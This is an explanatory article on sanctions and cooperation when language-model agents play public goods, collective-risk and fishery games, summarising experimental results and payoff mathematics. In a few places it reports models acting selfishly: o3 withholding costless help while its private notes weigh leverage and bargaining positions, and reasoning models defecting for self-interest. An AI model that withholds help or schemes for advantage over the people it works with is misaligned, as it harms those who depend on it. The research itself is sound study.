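# Enforcement and Sanctions When Language Models Play Cooperation and Treaty Games

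## Social dilemmas, sanctions and how a language-model game is run

A social dilemma is a situation in which each player gains by defecting, but all are worse off if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Examples are overfishing and a climate agreement whose members would each prefer to let the others cut emissions. Economists have studied such situations for decades by paying volunteers to play simple games with the same structure. Since about 2023, researchers have also run these games with language-model agents, which receive the rules and history of a game as text and return a move each round. Much of this work is about enforcement, specifically whether agents will give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors and whether the threat of punishment changes what agents do.

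AI agents already act for different owners on shared systems. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites crawlers that competed for training data and knocked small code-hosting websites offline. Researchers also cast language models as states in simulated negotiations. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) warns that social simulations with such models increasingly inform real decisions, including policy.

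### Paying into a pot and taking from a stock

In a public goods game, each of N players receives an endowment e and chooses how much of it, c_i, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α and divides it equally among all N players, whoever paid. Player i ends the round with

π_i = (e − c_i) + α(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / N

where α is greater than 1 and smaller than N. Those two bounds create the dilemma. A token in the pot becomes α tokens, so the group gains from every contribution. Only α/N of a token comes back to the player who paid it in, so that player loses.

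*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, an experiment on punishment and the hormone cortisol, uses a game with four players, 20 units each and a multiplier of 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each player gets 32. If one player keeps all 20 units and the others contribute theirs, the pot grows from 60 to 96 and each player gets 24, so the free rider ends with 44. If nobody contributes, all four stay at 20. A player therefore gains 12 units by keeping their 20 instead of contributing them, whether or not the others contribute.

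In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock that regrows only if enough is left. The usual example is a village fishing a lake. Willis and colleagues use a version with two moves. When the stock is S and there are n players, a restrained player takes S/2n and an intensive one takes twice that. The remaining stock, S′, then grows by 2S′(1 − S′/k), up to a ceiling k. Suppose there are four players and the stock starts at its ceiling of 16. If all four show restraint, each takes 2 and the stock falls to 8 and grows back to 16, so they can repeat this indefinitely. If one player is intensive and takes 4, the stock recovers only to 13.5, so everyone's next harvest is smaller. If all four take 4, the stock is gone after one round and cannot regrow.

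In the public goods game, a free rider withholds tokens for one round, and the next round starts with fresh endowments. Damage in the common-pool game carries over between rounds, so if a sanction comes a round late, the resource may already be gone.

### Cooperators, defectors and enforcers

A cooperator contributes to the common good or keeps its take within the cap, a stated upper limit on what one player or the whole group may take in a round. A defector contributes little or takes more than the cap, and a defector who lives off others' contributions is also a free rider. An enforcer is a player or institution that detects defection and imposes a sanction for it. A sanction is any penalty or reward attached to another player's conduct. A player who contributes and also punishes is both a cooperator and an enforcer, and a defector can also be an enforcer by punishing other defectors.

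Researchers set different thresholds for cooperation, which is easy to miss when comparing percentages. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts a player who contributes at least 15 of 20 tokens as a high contributor and one who contributes 5 or fewer as a free rider. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) counts any contribution above zero as cooperative. A player who gives one token out of 20 is therefore a free rider under the first rule and a cooperator under the second. In the second paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a cooperation rate of 100% in groups without a manager or communication, although it gives only half of its endowment on average.

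The roles describe how a model behaves in a particular game and are a poor guide to its general character. Seyedin and colleagues found that Qwen Plus contributed nothing when it played only with copies of itself, but contributed in every round, almost 19 tokens out of 20 on average, in groups with four other models. Those groups also had a chat channel and an elected manager who could punish, so the change can't be attributed to the other models alone. Grok 3 contributed in only 16% of cases when left alone, yet groups that it managed earned nearly as much as groups under the best manager, Claude. With five trials per condition, the figures are imprecise, but Qwen Plus's change from contributing in 0% of rounds to 100% is hard to attribute to chance.

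### When a penalty deters, and who pays for it

Suppose that a player can gain g by defecting, and that an enforcer imposes a penalty F on defectors with probability p. Defection then costs pF on average, and the penalty deters when

pF ≥ g

In the four-player example, g is 12, so an inspector who catches half of all free riders must fine them at least 24 units. An inspector who catches a quarter of them must fine them at least 48, more than the 44 units a free rider earns. If a fine cannot exceed a player's earnings from the round, no fine is large enough once the chance of detection drops below about 27%, and only better monitoring helps.

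The condition assumes that a player cares about expected earnings and knows both p and F. People often violate the first assumption. The second doesn't hold for a language-model agent unless the prompt states p and F or the agent can work them out from the history.

The condition also leaves out the cost of punishing to the enforcer. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players pay to punish one another in a game with the same payoffs as the example above. After each round of contributions, players saw what the others had given and could assign them punishment points. Each point reduced the target's earnings from that round by a tenth. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4, and ten cost 30.

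Suppose the three cooperators in the example each assign one point to the free rider, who has 44 tokens. Each cooperator pays 1 token, and the free rider drops to 30.8, slightly less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing. If one of the three assigns no point, that player saves a token, but the free rider keeps 35.2 and is again better off than if it had contributed, unless someone else assigns the missing point. The benefit of punishment comes only in later rounds, if the free rider starts to contribute, and it goes to everyone, including the player who did not punish.

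Costly punishment is therefore a public good of its own. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, compare the sanctioning system to forests and grazing land, which people can also exploit. Second-order free riding means cooperating but leaving others to punish defectors. It is harder to deal with than ordinary free riding because second-order free riders contribute in full, so a punisher who looks only at contributions will see nothing wrong.

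The remedy in the model by Chen and colleagues is to have a random fraction of the cooperators punish each time and split the cost. In a population where everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, this makes full cooperation stable if the fine and the fraction are large enough and there are plenty of cooperators to begin with. Full defection is also stable, and more starting points lead to it than to full cooperation. Another remedy is to give the job to a leader or a central body, which raises the problem of how the leader uses that power.

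### What people do

Selfish players should never use the points in Fehr and Gächter's game. Punishing in the last round brings the punisher nothing, and backward induction (reasoning from the last round to the first) extends this to every earlier round. With no threat of punishment, nobody should contribute either. The 112 students who played behaved quite differently. Fehr and Gächter had them play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, either in fixed groups of four or in groups that changed every round. These are the average contributions out of 20 tokens:

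| Groups and rounds | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The further a player's contribution fell below the others' average, the more the others punished that player. People paid to punish even in the changing groups, where they had almost no chance of meeting the target again.

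Punishment can raise contributions and still lower earnings, because both the punisher and the target lose tokens. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested this with 7,100 people under 360 different sets of rules. In their main wave of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. Efficiency measures a group's earnings on a scale from 0 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation). Punishment cut efficiency by 44% in some settings and raised it by 43% in others, and whether players could talk to each other was the best single predictor of which would happen. "Punishment works for humans" is therefore too crude a benchmark for language models, and experiments need to report earnings as well as contributions.

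Field evidence points to milder enforcement. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and other jointly managed commons. Ostrom could not find specific rules that separated the successes from the failures, because the rules varied too much from place to place, but the long-lived commons shared some broader features. Users watched how much others took, or appointed monitors who answered to them, and they used graduated sanctions, which start very low and grow if the same person keeps breaking the rule. The researchers found no case of the "grim trigger", a strategy popular in game theory in which one violation ends cooperation for good.

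### The parts of a language-model game

The experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues is fairly typical. Seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds of a public goods game, and in each round they also choose between a group that allows punishments and rewards and a group that does not. A program sends each copy its own prompt, which gives the rules and the payoff formula in words, the round number, and the player's earnings so far. The prompt also includes a history of up to five rounds, covering what the player did, the reasons it gave at the time, and what the other players contributed, earned and spent on sanctions. The model replies in a fixed format with a short justification and a number. The program reads the number, calculates everyone's payoff, adds the round to the history and sends the next prompts.

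The agent's only memory of the game is the history in its prompt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues shuffle the players' labels every round, so an agent can punish whoever just gave little but cannot track a particular defector across rounds. (Fehr and Gächter hid their players' identities in a similar way.) Willis and colleagues show only the number of cooperators in the previous round. Unlike in the usual format, they ask a model once for a complete strategy, which the same model then turns into code. This makes games with hundreds of players practical, but it tests the plan a model writes in advance rather than its reaction to events.

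Visibility can change the outcome by itself. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) compares anonymous with public moves, both when the end of the game is certain and when it is uncertain. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied how many of the other players' past moves each of ten agents could see, and their public goods group did best when agents saw none. They suggest that agents imitate what they observe, so free riding spreads. They tested only one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and larger models may not behave the same way. The result is still a reason not to assume that transparency helps, even though an enforcer has to see a defection before punishing it.

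The number of runs usually gets too little attention. A run is one complete game, and because the agents in it react to each other, a run with seven agents and 15 rounds is closer to one independent observation than to 105. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times, but ran two expensive ones, o1-preview and o3-mini-high, only once. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* has three runs per condition. Ye and colleagues used 30 runs. Large differences between models are still informative with three or five runs, but small ones are mostly noise.

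Most experiments fill every seat with the same model, which makes the model's behaviour easier to isolate but gives little evidence about what happens when different owners pick different models. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested both arrangements in a game where agents harvest a shared orchard. A team made up entirely of Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive far longer than the other single-model teams did. A mixed team of five models, including Claude Opus 5.5, exhausted its orchard as fast as those other teams.

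Studies also word their prompts differently. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately don't give the player a goal. The prompts in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tell the model to maximise its total points in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of a social dilemma, so an agent that defects has arguably just followed the instruction. One of these prompts calls the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", and another, with identical payoffs, describes defection as exploiting the other person for personal gain.

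Changing a prompt's wording or layout can change how a model plays, even when the meaning stays the same. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same description of a strategic player as plain prose, a bullet list and a table, and its cooperation rate varied by up to 76 percentage points, while another model's varied by 1 point. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports that a trivial rephrasing of a suggested contribution took the same model from largely ignoring the suggestion to largely following it. Some results did persist when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's parameters and rewrote the prompt as a story: Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected. However, they checked only those two models, and many experiments in this field use only one prompt.

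## Which models cooperate and which defect when nobody can punish

To judge what a sanction adds, researchers first need to know how agents behave without one. The average contribution isn't enough, because very different players can have the same average. An unconditional giver contributes whatever the others do. A reciprocator contributes as long as enough of the others do. An opportunist contributes only while it benefits from doing so, for example because defecting now would make the others stop cooperating later. In a group of copies of one model, any of these players might contribute everything in almost every round.

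Givers, reciprocators and opportunists need different enforcement. Givers need none, although a single free rider can exploit them indefinitely. Reciprocators mainly need protection from the first defector, since they respond by withdrawing cooperation, which spreads the damage. Opportunists need a penalty that still applies when future cooperation no longer has any value.

Replacing a model's copies with scripted partners that defect shows whether it keeps contributing regardless. A final round with partners that have cooperated so far shows whether it was cooperating only for the sake of later rounds. A case where contributing benefits nobody is also useful, because neither generosity nor self-interest would explain a contribution there. A model that still contributes is probably following a habit, such as splitting every target equally.

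### Partners that follow a script

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open-weight models in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma against generous and extortionate partners. Each player scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. Generous partners always cooperate after the model has cooperated, and sometimes after it has defected. Extortionate partners defect in the first round, never cooperate after the model has defected, and only sometimes cooperate after it has cooperated.

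Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated much more often with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The difference was 53 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 33 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Cooperation rates with the two kinds of partner differed by only 2 points for a third reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, and by 7 points for Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Llama 3.1 8B, also instruction-tuned, cooperated slightly more with extortionate partners. It was 28 points more likely to cooperate after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, which makes it easy to exploit.

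Larger models distinguish much more sharply between partners. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation (62%, against 42% for a bad one). The three models clearly do not cooperate unconditionally, but it is harder to say whether they are reciprocators or opportunists. They did not all behave alike in the last round, where the difference should show.

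Jung and colleagues also built societies of five copies of a model and instructed two of them to keep cooperating and forgive defections. Among the uninstructed agents, the presence of these two raised cooperation by about 9 points for reasoning models and lowered it by about 10 points for Llama and Gemma. In a one-round test, announcing that a move would go on a public record raised cooperation by 12 points among reasoning models and 4 points among the others, so publicity alone is a fairly weak substitute for punishment.

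### A fair share at any risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a collective-risk game, which was designed to study climate cooperation. Six players each start with 40 units and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120 units, everyone keeps their remaining units. Otherwise, everyone loses them with probability p.

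If a group splits the target equally, each member pays 20 and is certain to keep 20. If nobody pays, each member keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so paying leaves the group better off only when p is above one half. At p = 0, any money paid is wasted. The table gives the average total that each agent paid when it played with copies of itself. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral wording and added that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered.

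| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Original prompt, 10% and 90% risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

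Under the original prompt, four of the five models paid about as much when there was no disaster to prevent as when there was one. Neutral wording alone barely changed this. Stating the goal ended most of the pointless payments, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk. A very risk-averse player might also pay at 10% risk, so the no-risk columns are better evidence that a model pays out of habit. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target half the time at 90% risk and never at 10%.

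In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT usually identified the more profitable plan at each risk level but still contributed their usual share, so most of the models weren't simply confused about the payoffs.

The paper's title slightly overstates the case about partners. For every model except Grok, the type of scripted partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments, while risk explained at most 5%. The models did respond to partners, but not very profitably. They played only 186 of 1,000 scripted games optimally, and in all 186 the best total happened to be the fair share. With partners who always paid the maximum, Grok 4.20 paid another 16 units per game after the outcome was settled, and Qwen3-235B paid another 8. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of these extra payments may be due to poor arithmetic.

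A group of fair-share players can also miss its target if one member defects late. Qwen3-235B tended to contribute its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because exact fair shares leave nothing extra to cover a late defector's missing contribution.

### When users copy whatever earns most

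Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write their strategies in words and translate them into code. For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies with a Collective attitude and 512 with a Selfish one, and the prompts rotated synonyms such as "prosocial" and "opportunistic". The games were a public goods game, a common-pool game and a collective-risk game in which half the group must contribute. The researchers then ran each program against every possible history of a four-player, seven-round game. These are the percentages of cooperative moves:

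| Model and attitude | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Collective | 68 | 79 | 51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Selfish | 8 | 19 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Collective | 39 | 70 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Selfish | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Collective | 67 | 91 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Selfish | 9 | 24 | 15 |

Many of these histories contain a lot of defection, so a strict reciprocator gets a low score. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies were closest to cooperating only if all three other players had just cooperated, while for Claude's and GPT's, one other cooperator was roughly enough. In actual play, Gemini's public goods groups sustained cooperation best, even when every strategy was Selfish. Its Selfish strategies cooperated much more than the other models' did until the final round and then defected, as an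 opportunist would.

The researchers next simulated 512 users who each compared earnings with another user chosen at random and tended to copy the model and attitude of whoever had earned more. In groups of four, welfare settled at 65% of the possible range in the public goods game, 57% in the collective-risk game and 91% in the common-pool game. In groups of 64, it fell to 4%, 23% and 15% respectively, and at least four in five users had chosen the Selfish attitude.

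Small groups help because some of them consist entirely of Collective agents, who then earn a lot. If half of all users choose Collective, about one in eight of those users will be in a group of four where everyone else chose it too. In a group of 64 this almost never happens. The public goods result has a second cause. The multiplier stays at 2 whatever the group size, so contributors lose more of each unit they contribute in larger groups. They get back half of it in a group of four and about 3% in a group of 64.

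In a similar simulation by Huynh and colleagues, a larger population did better. The results are compatible, because their groups always had six members and only the pool they were drawn from grew. When the whole population was a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, since the member who pays least always earns the most. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. With 30 agents, selection favoured Gemini, which paid exactly its fair share, at moderate and high risk.

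### Whether reasoning makes models defect

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave models a one-round game in which four players each keep or contribute 100 points, and the experimenters double the contributions and share them out. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 20. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in 100 trials and its reasoning version in 2. With reasoning, contributions fell from 23 trials to 0 for DeepSeek's models, but only from 99 to 93 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The versions compared may differ in more than reasoning, but GPT-4o's contribution rate also fell, from 96% to 33%, when the researchers made it reason in 15 steps. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also found that reasoning models cooperated less in their repeated game.

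A contribution of 100 returns only 50 to the contributor, so a selfish player should keep the money. In one trial, GPT-4o's last reasoning step was to ensure its self-interest, although it was never prompted to be selfish. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that o3 withheld help in a task where it lost nothing by helping, and that its private notes often mentioned leverage and bargaining positions. GPT-4.1-mini also did badly on that task, but from incompetence.

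*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) compared 41 open-weight models in six games. On a scale from 0 (best for the group) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), reasoning variants were only 0.02 closer to the selfish end, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.11, which does not rule out a moderate effect. Asking models to think step by step made no difference, and larger models cooperated more. The average for reasoning variants includes a game in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort, so nobody gains by slacking when the others work hard. Reasoning could increase cooperation in that game and reduce it in public goods games, leaving the average almost unchanged.

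Some of the defection may come from an earlier stage of training, when models are fine-tuned on example answers. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained models from seven families with two later versions of each, one fine-tuned on example answers and one trained further on preferences or rewards. In 200-round public goods games with the last 40 rounds visible, the pretrained models contributed 57% to 60% of the time, depending on the payoffs, and the later versions contributed 31% to 43% of the time. Most of the drop came with the fine-tuning on example answers. Some of the pretrained models' cooperation may be noise, since in a version of the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated 53% to 54% of the time whatever the payoffs, close to the 50% expected from random choice.

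Increasing the visible history from 2 rounds to 40 also lowered cooperation more at each stage of training, by about 1 point in the pretrained models, 8 after fine-tuning and 11 after the final stage. Cooperation can fall sharply even when a model doesn't write out its reasoning. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B answered without written reasoning and fell from 99% cooperation with one visible round to 25% with 80, while Gemma 3 12B stayed at 100%.

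Instructions also affect cooperation. Jung and colleagues told their models to maximise their total score. Qwen3-8B calculated that if its partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1, which is always more. This is correct for a single round but ignores how the partner will react in later rounds. Adding a sentence saying that the best move in a round may not give the best total widened Qwen's gap between generous and extortionate partners from 53 to 80 points, but it didn't help Llama. Prompt wording could also have affected Li and Shirado's results, since they used only one wording per game.

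Reasoning most plausibly makes models follow the payoffs they are considering more closely. This favours defection in a one-round game and often favours reciprocity when the partner can retaliate. That explanation fits most of these results, though not o3's refusal to give free help. It is also consistent with large differences between models, such as the range from 1.5% cooperation for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

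### What prosocial preferences can replace

An agent that cares about the group needs less enforcement. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, describe such an agent as maximising

V_i = u_i + λW

where u_i is its own payoff, W is the whole group's payoff and λ is the weight it gives to the group. A selfish agent has λ = 0. In the earlier four-player public goods example, free riding gains a player 12 units and costs the group as a whole 12. If fines go to the other players, so that they don't change the group's total, the expected fine needed to deter free riding is 12(1 − λ). That is 12 units for a selfish player, 6 at λ = 0.5 and nothing at λ = 1.

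Their theorem concerns cases where no fine can make the group's best outcome an equilibrium for selfish agents. These cases can arise because a rule can depend only on what the enforcer observes, so it must treat two situations alike if they look the same to the enforcer, even when they call for different actions. If such cases occur, selfish agents lose some welfare on average under any rule, whereas the best outcome is an equilibrium for agents with a large enough λ.

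The loss follows almost immediately from the assumption. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails if contracts can cover everything relevant or attach unlimited transfers to the right outcome. Its practical importance depends on how often real agreements leave such gaps.

Researchers tested five models in a prisoner's dilemma where an enforced contract could cover whether an agent cooperated but not how much effort it made. Agents told to maximise their own payoff cooperated 82% of the time but shirked on effort, and scored 39 out of 100 for efficiency. Agents told to maximise the group's total scored over 99 even without a contract. Models given neither instruction scored 9 without a contract, 87 with an enforced one and 89 with an unenforced one. This weakens the conclusion that developers must build in prosociality, because agreement without enforcement produced most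 of the efficiency gain in models that had not been told to be prosocial. Without contracts or instructions, the researchers estimated λ at roughly zero for every model except GPT-4o.

In the commons test, agents fished a shared pond and could agree on limits. Groups made up entirely of prosocial agents caught about 120 more units in total than groups with none, and their pond lasted four months longer on average. Informal contracts raised the catch by about 30 units. Enforced contracts did not raise it. When regrowth was predictable, they lowered it by about 28 units, because agents set the caps too low and renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was inefficient.

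These gains depend on who else is in the group. A single selfish agent can still make cooperation collapse while earning more than the others, so prosocial agents need some way to check each other's dispositions. Training for the group's benefit doesn't guarantee a stable disposition. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on collective rewards. In a public goods game, the smaller version's contributions peaked at step 100 of training, collapsed by step 150 and only partly recovered by step 200. When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout.

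## Whether agents keep to a cap on extraction

In a public goods game, the rules state the maximum contribution, so a shortfall is easy to see. In a common-pool game, agents and enforcers first need to know how much extraction is too much. Researchers use words such as "limit" and "cap" for four different things.

The biological limit is the most a group can take without leaving a smaller stock for the next round. This limit depends on the stock's size and how fast it regrows, whether or not anyone knows what the limit is. A worked-out cap is an agent's own estimate of that limit. An agreed cap is a number the group settles on in conversation or by a vote. An imposed cap comes from a rule that binds every player, including those who object, and there may be a penalty for exceeding it.

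An agent might take 20 tons because it wrongly thinks that amount is safe, or it might take 20 after agreeing to take only 10. The damage to the stock is the same, but a penalty is a poor remedy for a miscalculation, so it matters whether an experiment has found miscalculation or a broken agreement.

Whoever imposes a cap can also set it too high. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four players share a pool that starts at $120, and the program doesn't let an ordinary player take more than $30 per round. If all four players take the maximum, they still empty the pool in one round.

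### The fishery month by month

Much of the evidence comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents fish a lake that starts with 100 tons. Each month, they privately choose their catches. The program carries out all five choices at once and shows everyone who took what, and the agents then talk freely. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. The game lasts 12 months, but it ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons, because the stock then never recovers. Versions with a shared pasture and a polluted river use the same mathematics.

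Because the remaining fish double, a group that takes half the stock will find the same stock next month. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses the same fishery, gives this half as the biological limit. The limit is 50 tons for the group, or 10 per agent, when the stock is 100 tons, and it falls to 40 tons, or 8 per agent, when the stock is 80.

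Suppose that one fisher takes 20 tons in the first month and the other four take 10 each. They remove 60 tons, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. The table shows the stock before fishing in each month, depending on what the group does next:

| From the second month on | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fisher keeps taking 20, the others 10 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
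| Everyone takes 10 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Everyone takes 6 once, then 10 again | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the overfishing continues, the group empties the lake in the third month. If one fisher exceeds the cap just once and everyone then goes back to 10 tons each, the collapse is only delayed by a month, because 10 tons each is sustainable only when the lake is full.

To repair the breach, the group has to leave 50 tons in the lake, so it can take only 30 of the 80. That is 20 tons less than usual, twice the original excess, because the missing fish would have doubled. The overfisher can't make up for this alone in one month. Even if it takes nothing, the other four take their usual 10 tons each, and the remaining 40 tons double to 80 again. Restitution therefore takes the fewest fish if the overfisher returns them before the stock doubles.

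The others can also compensate for an agent that always overfishes. If one agent always takes 20, the other four can keep the lake full by taking 7.5 each, but the overfisher then earns more than two and a half times as much as each of them.

### Whether models can work out the limit

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. They ran each model five times in each of the three settings. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. Eight other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, never did.

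In separate tests, the researchers asked each model questions about the simulation without having it play. When a model had to choose a catch on its own, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also survived much longer in the game (R² = 0.92), and so did models that could calculate the sustainable limit (R² = 0.76 when the question said that everyone would take equal amounts, and 0.82 when it didn't). These are correlations across a small number of models, and a more capable model would probably do better at both the tests and the game. Still, they suggest that many of the agents that emptied the lake didn't know the limit.

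The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, with the correct amount filled in for the current stock. They called this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Adding the sentence lengthened survival by four months on average.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery game with three runs for most models. Fisheries run by GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 always lasted 12 months, while those run by the other models usually collapsed within two. These are some of their results with and without the added sentence, given as the average catch per agent over the whole game. A group that fishes sustainably can catch at most 120 tons per agent.

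| Model | Months survived | Catch per agent | Months survived with the sentence | Catch per agent with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20 | 12 | 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 29 | 12 | 89 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 23 | 12 | 66 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 27 | 6.7 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 71 | 12 | 116 |

The clearest case is GPT-4o-mini. Without the sentence, each of its five agents took exactly 20 tons in the first month, an equal share of all the fish in the lake. They divided the wrong quantity fairly, like the models that paid a fair share towards a target regardless of the risk. Once they had the right number, they kept to it perfectly for a year, with no penalty for exceeding it. GPT-4o never overfished, but it caught only 59% of what it could have, and the sentence raised this to 97%.

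Agents seem to benefit more from a number in the prompt than from the prompt's moral content. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, confirmed that universalization helps but traced most of the gain to the numerical instruction. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently outperformed abstract ethical ones. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implicit. Warning agents when the stock runs low can also help. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a fishery where agents are warned at 40% and again at 20% of capacity.

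Both replications also found that small models trained in reasoning can succeed. Silverio and colleagues reached a sustainable outcome with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models often did worse in public goods games, where a selfish player gains by contributing nothing. But in the fishery, even a selfish agent has a reason to leave fish for next month, so better reasoning can lead to restraint.

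Arithmetic doesn't explain every failure. Curvo and colleagues also wrote a version, which they describe as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, in which housemates give up some of their payoff to remove accumulating trash. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B had all emptied the lake within two months, but they kept the house liveable for all 12 months without a stated limit. In some of these conversations the agents discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, which they never did in the fishery. A model may know an arrangement that works in one situation but fail to use it in another with the same numbers.

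A model may also keep to a stated number without understanding the limit. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested this in a one-round game with seven models, including GPT-5.4. Four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens. If the group takes X in total, each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X, so the group earns the most when it takes 46 tokens, or 11.5 per player. Selfish players would take about 18 each, and the resource collapses if the total exceeds 92.

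The prompt gave a pre-filled figure and said that the player could change it. The researchers measured how much this raised the probability that a model would answer with that figure. On average, all six figures tested raised it, and the selfish figure of 18 raised it most. Even 26 had some effect, although four players who each took that many would take 104 tokens and destroy the resource. The effect was weaker when the prompt invited the model to choose any number it preferred. The researchers turned off the GPT models' reasoning, so the results describe an immediate reaction. They also concern a suggestion, which is weaker than a quota, but they still show a risk in relying on a stated cap, since agents may follow one that is much too high.

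### Agreeing on a limit and repairing a breach

When Piatti and colleagues removed the conversations from GovSim for the four models that had survived more than 10% of the time, overuse rose by 22%. In most of the conversations, the agents had agreed on a cap at or below the biological limit, and GPT-4-turbo often argued for a lower cap than necessary. Conversation can't prevent overfishing in the first month, because the agents fish before they first talk.

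The researchers also tested whether an agreement survives a newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents played for three months before a fifth joined. The newcomer didn't know the history, and its prompt told it to maximise its own profit without caring about the others. Across five runs in each of three settings, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. That is a drop from 8 of 15 runs to 5, which could be chance. The fall in the average catch from 66 to 35 units is stronger evidence of an effect. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large amount at first and cut back after the others talked to it.

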